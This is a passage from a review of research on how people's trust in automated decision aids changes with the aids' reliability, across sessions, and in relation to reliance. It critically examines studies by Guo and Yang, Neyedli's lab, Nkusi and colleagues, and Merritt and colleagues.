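The two kinds of adjustment differ in size, which is a reason for caution. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a failure lowered trust by four or five points on average, whereas under the two-kernel rule with typical values, forecasts can fall by more than 40 points after two failures. This is not a direct comparison, because the tasks differed and averages hide large individual reactions. Asking the same people for both ratings after each trial would be an easy way to make one.

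There is also some evidence that recent events count more in trust ratings. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), people worked with on-screen agents that differed in capability and strategy. For the group that saw capability vary over a short time, a model that accounted for the order of events predicted trust better than ordinary regression did. The improvement in predicting the next trial's rating was moderate, and the paper says only that recency bias "may" affect how people weigh what they see.

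### Predicting one person's trust in real time

If trust follows a rule, a computer could estimate an operator's trust from the aid's record, and the operator wouldn't have to rate it after every trial. Designers could use these estimates to decide when an aid should warn or reassure the operator. Asking for fewer ratings would also interrupt operators less and might reduce the measurement reactivity that Torner found.

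Guo and Yang tested this with data from the 39 participants mentioned above, who each completed 100 trials. Four simulated drones searched for threats while participants also did a tracking task with a joystick. The prediction works in four steps:

1. The computer fits the beta model to the complete ratings of 38 earlier users. This shows which starting values and weights are common.
2. The new user rates their trust after each of the first ten trials. The computer then looks for the starting values and weights that fit these ratings well without being too unusual among the earlier users.
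3. From then on, it updates its estimate of trust after every success or failure of the aid, without asking the user anything.
4. Whenever the user gives another rating, it recalculates the person's values and corrects the estimate.

With a rating every ten trials after the initial ten, Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a more recent model. Guo and Yang had to adapt the other two models to use only the aid's performance, which probably put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because it normally also uses the person's behaviour.

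Asking more often improved the predictions, but only gradually:

| Trials between ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 0.085 |

Lengthening the initial rating period had even less effect. Going from 5 to 40 trials reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

An error of 7 points is small enough to distinguish someone who trusts the aid at 80 from someone who trusts it at 50. But it is larger than the average change after a single failure in the memory experiment, so the model may predict a person's general level of trust better than their reaction to a particular event. Guo and Yang also do not compare the model with the simplest prediction, that trust has not changed since the last rating. That prediction would be hard to improve on once someone's trust has stabilised.

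### Three types of user

The model predicted some people's ratings much worse than others'. Guo and Yang divided their participants into three types, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same types in a larger experiment. In that experiment, 130 participants each completed 100 trials of a similar tracking and threat detection task. The automated detector was less reliable than Guo and Yang's, with a reliability between 62% and 70%.

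Most participants (91) were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the beta model predicts. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low throughout. The remaining 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. The geometric mean trust rating was about 0.57 for the Bayesian decision makers and 0.12 for the disbelievers. The disbelievers' trust was far below the reliability of the detector, which was right more than 60% of the time.

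Disbelievers followed the detector without checking the images in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers. Their extra checking took time away from the tracking task, where they scored lower, and did not significantly improve their detection score.

Among the Bayesian decision makers, the fitted weights averaged 2.2 for a success and 1.9 for a failure, so failures did not count for more. Among disbelievers, the averages were 0.4 for a success and 6.5 for a failure. If these averages are representative, a strong negativity bias may occur mainly in a minority of people, while most react more to failures only when they expect successes.

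The three types are partly a product of the method. Chung and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how badly the beta model predicted their ratings, so an oscillator is someone the model fits poorly. That could happen for several reasons, including careless use of the slider. The name "Bayesian" is also slightly misleading, because a person can fit the beta model closely while giving failures far too much weight.

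### Can personality predict the type?

Before the task, participants completed a survey of 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed between the types. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect and "masculinity", which on this scale means support for distinct gender roles. With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, and the oscillators' profile is especially uncertain because there were only 14 of them.

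Chung and Yang used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted type. It was right 70% of the time, which is no better than labeling every participant a Bayesian decision maker, since that type made up 70% of the sample. However, the tree identified 88% of disbelievers and all of the oscillators, whom the single label would miss entirely.

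Even these figures may be too optimistic. Chung and Yang describe testing the tree on the fifth of participants they had held back, which would be 26 people, but no whole number of people out of 26 comes to 70.0%. The reported results do fit the full sample of 130, with 91 correct predictions, including 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators. If the tree was tested on the full sample, the results include the people whose data was used to build it, and it would probably do worse with new people. It would also have mislabelled 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, who would make up about half of the people it labelled as disbelievers or oscillators.

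### Groups instead of individuals

Fitting a trust model to one person takes many ratings from that person, but a single model for everyone doesn't account for how much people differ. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) instead assign people to groups and fit one model to each group. A new user then needs to provide only enough ratings to identify their group.

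Liu and colleagues' participants watched a simulated automated car drive through ten intersections, sometimes braking late and hard, and rated their trust after each one. The researchers found a "confident" group and a "skeptical" group. Confident people started with higher trust, lost it more slowly when the car drove badly, and had more trust afterwards. Models fitted to these two groups predicted trust better than a general model or models based on simple demographic factors.

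In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising a simulated team of search robots. Participants could report at any time that their trust had gone up or down, and if they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused to ask them. The researchers classed about 59% of participants as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8% as optimistic (the reverse).

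These groups do not match Liu and colleagues' two or Chung and Yang's three, as expected given that the teams used different tasks and sorted people by different features. The researchers also partly choose the number of groups. Williams and colleagues settled on three because using more would have produced groups with only one member. Such groups can be useful for prediction even if they are not natural types of person.

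### Where real-time prediction fails

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. If reliability falls after a long good record, the model will at first overestimate the trust of anyone who reacts quickly to recent errors, as many of Hutchinson and colleagues' participants did. Gradual change may cause the opposite problem, since in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* trust did not follow block-to-block changes in reliability.

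The model also requires data, right after each trial, on whether the aid was correct. This is available in an experiment, but on a real patrol it may take hours to establish what a vessel was, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. The model records only success or failure, so it does not distinguish between a missed threat and a false alarm, which may affect trust quite differently.

A few ratings can correct a prediction that has gone wrong, but they help least with oscillators, people whose trust swings widely, because a rating from ten trials ago is weak evidence of their current trust. Oscillators would have to rate their trust so often that there would be little point in predicting it.

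The same person may also react differently on different occasions. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to one run of the search task and tested them on a second run after a rest of only 30 seconds. The models of the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller maximum errors than models fitted to each individual. The researchers' explanation is that some participants' trust responded differently in the second run, so the individual models had fitted details of the first run that no longer applied. However, the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a small group is less likely to include someone whom the model predicts very badly.

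## Does trust follow reliability when it shifts, and what carries over between sessions?

People often reach roughly the right level of trust in an aid whose reliability stays the same. Outside the laboratory, an aid may get worse as its sensors age or better as its developers update it. People who return to an aid after a night away may also remember it as better or worse than it was.

Heather Neyedli's laboratory at Dalhousie University has published three closely related studies of an aid whose reliability changes in steps. The studies' results conflict, and the reason is not obvious.

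### Three studies of one task

In all three studies, participants looked at 300 images made up of blue and orange squares and had to say which colour covered more of each image. The majority colour always covered 51%. An automated aid recommended an answer for each image. The trials came in six blocks of 50. In the main comparison, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points from one block to the next. After every tenth trial, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the aid and their self-confidence.

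Both groups therefore used an aid that was right 75% of the time overall, and only the order differed. If trust followed reliability, one group's ratings would rise, the other's would fall, and the two would cross about halfway through.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found only half of this pattern. Their 98 participants played geologists testing soil samples. Before each block, they read that they were moving to a new site and that the aid's accuracy could vary with local conditions. In the group whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly while the aid was perfect and then fell after a delay. In the group whose aid got better, trust also fell, and it kept falling as the aid went from chance accuracy to perfect accuracy.

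Rittenberg and colleagues then gave another 49 people an aid that was 70% reliable at first and perfect from the fourth block on. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that people's trust is hard to regain once they have used a poor aid, and they advise releasing automation only when it is about 70% reliable.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the main comparison, but participants answered before seeing the recommendation and then chose whether to change their answer. Trust did not change in either group. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told participants the correct answer after every trial. Trust again did not change, but participants who began with the reliable aid trusted it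 more throughout.

| Study | People analysed | Feedback | Trust as the aid improved | Trust as the aid got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 98 | None | Fell | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, starting at 70% | 49 | None | Rose, then levelled off | Not tested |
| Holland and colleagues | 80 | None | Flat | Flat |
| Holland and Neyedli | 80 | Every trial | Flat and lower | Flat and higher |

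### Judging an aid without feedback

Participants who never learned the correct answers could judge the aid mainly by how often it agreed with them. Suppose a participant is right with probability p when working alone, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Someone who gets 70% of images right will agree with the worst aid 50% of the time and with the perfect one 70% of the time, so a 50-point difference in reliability produces only a 20-point difference in agreement. Each ten-point step in reliability adds only two agreements in a block of 50, and chance alone often changes the number of agreements by three or four. People are therefore unlikely to notice a single step, although an attentive person might notice that the aid agreed with them about 25 times in the first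 block and 35 times in the last.

This calculation may also explain why, in both of Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in themselves. Someone who is right 90% of the time would see four more agreements per step instead of two. The explanation works only if the confident participants were better at the task. If they weren't, their confidence might have led them to blame the aid for disagreements caused by their own errors.

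The lack of feedback can explain why trust failed to rise as the aid improved, but less obviously why it kept falling. People may have started with more trust than a 50% reliable aid deserved and lowered it slowly, which would explain the decline in the early blocks but not in the last two, when the aid was right at least 90% of the time. Boredom over 300 nearly identical trials doesn't easily explain the decline either, because the group that started at 70% did just as many trials and their trust rose.

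Holland and Neyedli's participants did get feedback, so they could count the aid's errors, but their trust still did not follow reliability. A lack of feedback therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback because the studies differed in other ways.

### First impressions

The same experiment provides the best evidence that first impressions last. By the last block, the group that had started with a perfect aid was using one no better than chance, while the other group had a perfect aid. The first group still reported more trust, even though feedback had given both groups enough information to reverse their opinions.

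The statistical support for this difference is weaker than it looks. Holland and Neyedli report F(1, 452) = 28.1, but a comparison of two groups containing 80 people in total has at most 78 degrees of freedom for error, the second number in the brackets. The analysis appears to have treated the six blocks from each person as if they came from different people. If each person's ratings were nearly the same in all six blocks, the correct F would be about a sixth as large, or 4.7, which is still significant (p ≈ 0.03) but much less convincing.

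Holland and colleagues found no significant difference between their two groups (p = 0.82). People who got no feedback on such difficult images may never have formed a clear first impression of the aid's accuracy that could last.

The comparison between starting at 50% and starting at 70% is also hard to interpret. In the first block, people with the 70% reliable aid trusted it less than people with the 50% reliable aid trusted theirs. If the worse aid had made a worse first impression, the ratings should have differed in the other direction. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70% group separately, so it may have been more sceptical from the start, and a group that starts with low trust has more room to rise. The 70% release threshold therefore needs more support. (They chose it because earlier research suggested that less reliable aids don't improve performance, and they did not test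 groups that started at 60% or 80%.)

The first experiment that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed tested first impressions more cleanly, by giving two groups different aids at the start and the same aid afterwards. It also gave feedback, and participants' forecasts moved towards the aid's actual reliability. But these participants were forecasting the next recommendation, whereas the Dalhousie participants rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system". People may use recent evidence to predict the next event but a more settled opinion to rate their trust. If so, some of the apparent insensitivity comes from the wording of the question.

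### Timing of the advice and the choice of participants

In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the aid's recommendation appeared before the image. In the two later studies, participants saw the image first, and Holland and colleagues also made them commit to an answer. They suggest that answering first may change how people see the advice relative to their own performance. Someone who has already chosen blue might treat the recommendation as a second opinion and pay less attention to the aid's general quality. But answering first also makes disagreements easier to notice, which should help people detect a change in reliability.

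The later studies also differed in their participants, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Most participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments came from a university's psychology participant pool. Trust changed in the two experiments with students and early advice but stayed flat in the two with online workers and late advice, so these studies cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of who took part.

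Some participants in the online samples may have answered carelessly. Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people and analysed 80, after removing those whose own answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. Someone who guessed on all 300 trials would pass this test only about once in a hundred attempts, so it removes nearly all guessers, but it also removes honest people who found the images too hard. The test checks only attention to the images, so a participant could pass by judging every image carefully and still click past 30 trust sliders without thinking, which would produce a flat line of trust ratings.

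Some evidence suggests that these participants noticed the changes in reliability. When their first answer differed from the aid's, the rate at which they switched to the aid's answer rose by about two percentage points per block in the improving group and fell by about three in the other group. Neither trend was significant on its own (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the two trends differed significantly. Reliance seems to have followed reliability weakly, while reported trust stayed the same.

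Accuracy is worse evidence of such an adjustment, even though it followed the aid's reliability much more clearly. Suppose a participant who is right 70% of the time switches in half of all disagreements, whatever the aid's quality. The participant's final accuracy is 60% with an aid that is right half the time and 85% with a perfect aid. Accuracy therefore rises by 25 points without any change in trust or reliance. Accuracy that follows the aid's reliability shows that people used its advice, but they may not have changed how much they used it.

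The 70% group had the opposite problem. Its trust rose as the aid improved, but its accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even in the three blocks where the aid was always right. In those blocks, participants must have overruled the aid in at least 15% of trials, despite their increased trust.

### Three days at a pasteurisation plant

Each of these experiments took place in a single online session. Rittenberg and colleagues' 300 trials would take little more than 20 minutes at the fastest possible pace. The results show how trust changes within one session, but a poor impression formed over a few minutes may not matter much after a month of daily use.

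Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiment ran over three days. According to Yang and colleagues, the first 10 of the 60 trials were practice, and participants could switch two pumps and a heater individually between manual and automatic control. Trust dropped after each of the two pump faults but recovered fairly soon.

The recovery was gradual. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation whose first experiment appears to be the same one, found that the effects of both one-time and continuing faults were spread over several trials. If operators had judged the plant only by its latest trial, their trust would have recovered fully as soon as it worked again.

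In a 1996 paper on a similar simulation, Muir and Moray reported that operators' trust changed very little with experience. This fits the idea that people form a fairly stable opinion early and that faults disturb it temporarily. Alternatively, the automation may have performed so consistently that operators had no reason to change their minds.

Lee and Moray could have used their three days of data to study how trust changes overnight, but their equation treats the ratings as one continuous series and has no term for the nights between sessions. This could matter for the second fault, which occurred on trial 40. If participants did 20 trials a day, that was the last trial of the second day. The next rating would then follow both a night's sleep and a trial without a fault, but the equation would treat the whole change in trust as an effect of the trial.

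### Separating a session from a break

To measure how trust changes between sessions, researchers need ratings at the end of one session and at the start of the next, before the person uses the automation again. For example, the radar operator could rate the vessel aid before and after work on three days.

| | Before work | After work | Change during the day | Change overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
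| Day 1 | 50 | 62 | +12 | −5 |
| Day 2 | 57 | 66 | +9 | −2 |
| Day 3 | 64 | 68 | +4 | |

The operator keeps 7 of the 12 points gained on the first day and 7 of the 9 gained on the second. Ratings taken only at the end of each day would show trust rising by 6 points in total, while ratings taken only in the morning would show a rise of 14. Neither would show that trust rose while the operator used the aid and dropped while they were away from it.

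An overnight drop in trust may have causes other than forgetting. The evening rating may be too high because the operator has just seen a run of correct labels, or because people feel more generous when they finish work. The operator may also have talked overnight to a colleague who dislikes the aid. Randomly assigning people to breaks of different lengths would help distinguish forgetting from an inflated evening rating, since forgetting should increase with time while the inflation should disappear by the next morning. A group that did the same number of trials without a break would show how much of the change came from practice alone.

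### Five drives in two weeks

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, collected trust ratings before and after every session. Participants drove a simulated 25-minute commute five times in a car that steered and controlled its own speed, but they had to watch the road and take over if necessary. The researchers left one or two days between drives because Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve suggests that most forgetting happens within about 30 hours. Each person took part over 9 to 13 days.

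Nkusi and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, the car handled everything until the last drive. Of the 30 people invited, 22 remained after three missed an appointment and five had technical problems. In the second, the car reached its limits five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain, and gave the driver four seconds' warning to take over. This study kept 23 of the 25 people invited.

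In the first study, trust before the fourth and fifth drives was clearly higher than before the first, but trust after the drives did not change significantly from one session to the next. On average, trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and dropped slightly during the breaks, and the drops shrank over time. The radar operator's table shows the same pattern. One explanation is that people came close to their final level of trust on the first day, then kept more of it over each successive break.

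The evidence for the drops is only suggestive, because Nkusi and colleagues saw them in the averages but did not test them separately. The study shows fairly well that trust survives a break of a day or two. Trust was higher before the fifth drive than before the first, which would not be the case if the breaks had erased what people learned.

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, after almost two hours of faultless driving in total, the car ignored a speed limit sign and drove towards a construction barrier without any warning. Average trust fell in both studies. There was no sixth drive, so we don't know whether trust in the car would have recovered by the next session, as trust in the pasteurisation plant did within a few trials.

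Drivers who regularly reached the car's limits trusted it less, averaging 3.21 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, compared with 3.54 for the others. They also reacted faster to the failure. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing the limits calibrated trust, but the two groups already differed before the first drive, when neither had reached a limit. The groups came from separate studies run about six months apart, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The difference also did not change significantly over the five drives, although it should have grown if repeated experience of the limits had caused it. The lower trust may therefore be due mostly to differences in who took part.

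Few other studies have followed drivers over several sessions. Nkusi and colleagues describe a road test of adaptive cruise control by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 drivers completed ten drives. Trust stabilised around the fifth drive and followed the power law of learning, in which the gap between current and final trust is proportional to the number of drives raised to a negative power. If the power is −1, half the initial gap remains at the second drive, a fifth at the fifth and a tenth at the tenth. Most of the change therefore happens early, so a study with one session would mainly capture trust when it is least settled.

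In another study they describe, 49 people used a more highly automated car on five consecutive days. Their trust increased over the week, even after an emergency in which the driver had to take over. In four-week field trials on motorways and similar roads, drivers became more likely over time to get distracted or take their hands off the wheel while the automation was on. Growing trust may explain this, but people also become careless with equipment simply because they are used to it.

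### Relationship equity

Most of the models in the previous section describe trust as a response to an aid's successes and failures. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* that long-term trust also depends on goodwill between the partners. They call this "relationship equity" and compare it to a bank balance. Each partner's helpful acts add to the balance and harmful acts reduce it, and the balance affects how the other partner interprets what happens next.

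The idea comes partly from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. A couple with a good history can get over a thoughtless remark that would start a serious argument in a bad relationship. De Visser and colleagues expect the same in human-robot teams. A robot's mistake should do little damage when the balance is high, but even a small mistake may cause a large loss of trust when the balance is negative.

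Calibration in this theory happens in a loop. A person predicts how trustworthy the robot is, judges how risky it is to depend on it, and adopts a more open or closed attitude towards it for the task. When they work together, the robot does better or worse than the person predicted. The person reduces this prediction error by changing their attitude, and may also change the working arrangement, such as by insisting on explicit rules when goodwill is low. De Visser and colleagues call this passive calibration. In active calibration, one partner realises that the other misjudges its abilities and tries to correct this with an explanation or an apology. The theory requires robots that can also calibrate actively, which most decision aids can't do.

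Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that relationship equity could explain why trust never recovered in the group that began with a 50% reliable aid, since the aid had used up its goodwill before it improved. But a bad start could also have lasting effects simply because people count successes and failures, and early failures remain in the count. To support the relationship equity theory, researchers would need to keep the aid's record the same for everyone, vary something else, such as whether it apologises, and show that this changes how people react to the next failure.

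The theory also conflicts with learning from surprise. If goodwill protects trust, a failure should do less damage after a long good history, but if people react to the difference between what they expected and what happened, it should do more. Nkusi and colleagues report that when the car failed on the fifth drive, trust seemed less volatile among drivers who had previously reached the car's limits. The difference was clearest at the failure itself. This hints at surprise, because the drivers with a perfect history should have had more goodwill to draw on. However, this observation also rests on average ratings rather than a separate test, and two hours in a simulator may be too short to build much of a relationship.

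De Visser and colleagues did not specify how to measure trust or relationship equity, and they say their model isn't ready for computational use. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. They also define longitudinal teamwork as lasting months to years, which is stricter than most definitions and would exclude Lee and Moray's three-day study and Nkusi and colleagues' two-week study.

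### Other systems and new versions

People usually have some opinion of a new aid before they use it, perhaps from using something similar or seeing it on a screen. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) showed about 80 people videos of systems such as autonomous vehicles performing well or badly. The videos changed how much participants trusted the systems, even though they had never used them. Participants could see each other's reactions, which may explain some of the effect.

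To measure how much trust transfers from one system to another, researchers could randomly give half the participants a reliable automated aid and the other half an unreliable one, then give everyone the same second aid. The difference between the two groups' trust ratings before they use the second aid would show how much trust carried over, and later ratings would show how long the effect lasts. Without random assignment, it is hard to know whether trust carried over or some people are more trusting in general.

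For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), researchers recruited 139 users of AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, for a four-week study with an unfamiliar chatbot. They asked, among other things, whether people's views of their own companion predict their views of the new chatbot. Even a strong correlation could come from a general liking for chatbots that people had before they formed either view. But the researchers can still check each week whether people's views of the new chatbot are getting closer to their views of their own companion.

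A software update raises a similar question, except that the aid's name and appearance usually stay the same. Suppose the operator has seen 100 labels from the old version of the vessel aid, 80 of them correct, and the new version then gets 38 of its first 40 right. If the operator weights all 140 labels equally, the estimated reliability rises from 80% to only 84%. If the operator counts the old record as only ten labels, the estimate rises to 92%, closer to the new version's observed 95%. The best weight for the old record depends on how much the developers changed, which they may not tell the operator.

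People may carry over trust or distrust from an earlier system even when told that the current one is new. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* reports a multi-day experiment in which researchers reminded participants each day that the autonomous system was different from those of earlier days. Participants rated their trust eight times in each six-minute trial. One could test whether the reminder works by comparing the first ratings on later days with those on the first day. If it works, people who had a bad system one day should start the next with about as much trust as those who had a good one.

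Rittenberg and colleagues' participants also had a reason to reconsider the aid before every block, because they had read that its accuracy might differ at the new site. The group whose aid improved still lost trust from one site to the next. Perhaps the warning was too vague, since it left open whether the aid would be better or worse.

### Months of use

Studies of real use over months often have to compare newer users of a system with more experienced ones. This can make experience appear to raise trust when, in fact, less trusting people have stopped using the system. Suppose 100 people start using an aid, half with a trust rating of 40 and half with a rating of 80, for an average of 60. If half of the low-trust group then stop using it and nobody's rating changes, the average among the remaining 75 people is 67. A survey would show higher trust among experienced users than among beginners.

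Following the same people avoids this problem only if the researchers also track those who leave. They can compare the early ratings of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed, and calculate each remaining person's change from their own first rating. In Nkusi and colleagues' first study, most losses came from technical problems that probably had little to do with trust. In a voluntary study of an AI assistant, people who dislike it are likely to drop out first.

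Individual changes in trust are also worth examining when the average stays flat, as in the two studies with online workers, because some people's trust may have risen while others' fell. A second session would help show whether these differences are stable, because people whose trust rose only because they moved the slider carelessly would have no particular reason to show the same rise again.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of AI users, trust changed in different directions for different aspects of the tools. Participants came to see AI as more reliable for solving problems but became more cautious about data safety. Their views on using it for academic theses changed most. A single trust rating would have combined these changes and might have shown very little change overall.

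The paper interprets the changes as a form of calibration. That may be right, but growing confidence in AI's reliability is calibrated only if it matches how reliable the tools were at the time. Developers replace AI models often enough that people who answer the same question several months apart may have different models in mind. Their trust could rise because they understand the tool better, because the tool has improved, or because they have stopped checking its answers. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to record which version each person used in each wave and measure how often it was right on the kind of work that person gave it.

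## Does better-matched trust lead to better use of recommendations?

Researchers want trust to match reliability mainly because they expect the match to improve decisions. An operator who trusts the vessel aid as much as its reliability warrants should accept the labels worth accepting and overrule the rest. In theory this is only partly true, and experiments support it less than one might expect.

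### The rule for appropriate reliance

When all errors are equally serious, the operator should follow the aid in any case where the aid is more likely to be right. This only makes a difference when the two disagree. Suppose the aid classifies 80% of vessels correctly, the operator classifies 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the aid is right for 20% of vessels (0.8 × 0.25), and only the operator is right for 15% (0.2 × 0.75). The aid is therefore right in 57% of disagreements, so the operator should follow it when they disagree.

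The rule compares the aid with the person, so no single level of reliability makes an aid worth following. Earlier meta-analyses estimated that aids begin to help at about 70% reliability. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this figure averages over very different studies and needs more examination before anyone applies it to a particular task.

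The rule also applies to each case separately, which is why resolution matters. Suppose half the vessels are close and half are distant. The aid is correct on 95% of the close ones and 65% of the distant ones, while the operator is correct on 75% of both.

| Policy | Close vessels | Distant vessels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Never follow the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
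| Follow it only for close vessels | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Follow it only for distant vessels | 75% | 65% | 70% |

An operator who trusts the aid at 80 for every vessel matches its average reliability exactly. Since 80 is more than 75, this operator always follows the aid and is right 80% of the time. Another operator trusts it at 85 for close vessels and 55 for distant ones, which is 10 points too low in both cases. This operator is worse calibrated on average, but correctly follows the aid only for close vessels and so is right 85% of the time.

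But the operator has to be fairly good at telling the two kinds of case apart. If they sort a share q of the vessels correctly, their accuracy is 70 + 15q percent, which is better than always following the aid only if q is above two thirds. Someone who sorts 60% of vessels correctly would do better to accept every label, even though they know something about the aid's weaknesses.

An adviser with lower average accuracy can be the more useful one, so trust that matches average accuracy can favour the wrong adviser. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) used advisers who were right 60% or 80% of the time and expressed high confidence in half of their advice. Some of them were always right when confident, so when unconfident, the 80% adviser of this kind was right 60% of the time and the 60% adviser only 20% of the time. If there are two possible answers,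 advice that is right 20% of the time is useful because one can choose the opposite. A person who did this would be right 90% of the time with the less accurate adviser, but at most 80% of the time with the more accurate one.

### When some errors cost more

If a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm, the operator may have to overrule the aid even when it is probably right. Aid B, from the first section, labelled 68 of 100 vessels harmless, and 4 of those were threats. Suppose missing a threat does 20 times as much harm as raising a false alarm. Accepting all 68 labels then does 4 × 20 = 80 units of harm, while treating all 68 vessels as threats raises 64 false alarms and does 64 units of harm. An operator with no other information should therefore overrule a label that is right 94% of the time. If a miss did only 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, accepting the labels would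 be better.

An operator who can also see the vessel has to combine that evidence with the label. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the standard rule for how strong the operator's own evidence must be. If p is the probability of a threat given the aid's label, and errors cost the same, then:

required evidence = (1 − p) / p

For a vessel that aid B labels harmless, this is 64 / 4 = 16. The operator should call the vessel a threat only if its appearance is at least 16 times as likely for a threat as for a harmless vessel. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the requirement falls to 16 / 20 = 0.8, so the operator should call the vessel a threat unless its appearance suggests it is harmless.

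The survey *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (2022) lists task risk, complexity and consequences among the factors that change the threshold for trust. It may be clearer to say that these factors change the threshold for reliance. An operator can correctly believe that a label is 94% likely to be right and still have good reason to reject it. Researchers who count every rejected correct label as disuse would misjudge this operator.

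### Merritt and colleagues' test

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested whether people with better-calibrated trust perform better. Participants screened X-ray images of bags with an automated aid whose reliability either rose from 80% to 95% or fell from 95% to 80%, changing by five percentage points with each block.

The researchers measured calibration in three ways. Perceptual accuracy is how close a person's estimate of the aid's reliability is to its true reliability at a given time. Perceptual sensitivity is how much that estimate changes when the aid's reliability changes, and trust sensitivity is how much the person's trust changes. Both sensitivities resemble the slopes calculated earlier.

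None of the three measures was strongly associated with task performance, and calibration was only weakly related to how well people detected the aid's failures. This is surprising if calibration is the main reason people use automation well. Several explanations are possible, with different implications for the value of calibration.

One possible explanation is that the aid's reliability varied too little. In a block of 50 bags, an aid that is 85% reliable makes only two or three more errors than one that is 90% reliable, and people may not notice. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* summarises evidence that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones.

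More importantly, the best policy may have been the same in every block. A participant who would be right about 70% of bags alone, and can't spot the aid's errors, should accept its answer whether it is 80% or 95% reliable. Someone who estimates the aid's reliability perfectly in each block would then act the same as someone whose estimate is always 75% or always 100%. Calibration affects this choice only when it changes whether a person thinks the aid is more accurate than they are. It could matter more in an experiment where the aid's reliability ran from 55% to 95%, because many participants would be more accurate than the aid at one end of the range and less accurate at the other.

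Noise in the measurements could also hide a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between calibration and performance is 0.5. If only half of the variation in the calibration scores is real and the rest is noise, and 70% of the variation in the performance scores is real, the expected correlation falls to:

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.30

Calibration would then seem to explain 9% of the differences in performance instead of 25%. Sensitivity is probably the noisier measure, because it depends on changes between a few ratings, each with its own error. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, Merritt and colleagues acknowledged that people with very high trust sensitivity might also overreact to changes in reliability. More precise ratings wouldn't solve that problem.

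The last explanation is that people may know how often an aid is wrong without knowing when. A screener who correctly believes that an aid is 90% reliable expects ten errors in a hundred bags but doesn't know which bags they will be in. To catch them, the screener has to see the knife that the aid missed, which depends on visual skill and how carefully they look. Knowing the aid's reliability might help them decide how carefully to look. In Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment, trust was also a poor guide to accepting the right advice when the aid gave no useful signal of its errors.

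The result is therefore fairly good evidence that knowing an aid's overall reliability did little to improve performance when the aid was always quite good. It is much weaker evidence about trust that distinguishes between kinds of case, because none of the three measures captured that.

### Studies in which trust predicts reliance

Calibration can improve decisions only if trust affects what people do, and the evidence on this is mixed. Some of the evidence that it does comes from *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), in which 32 participants supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the researchers varied how reliable its recommendations were.

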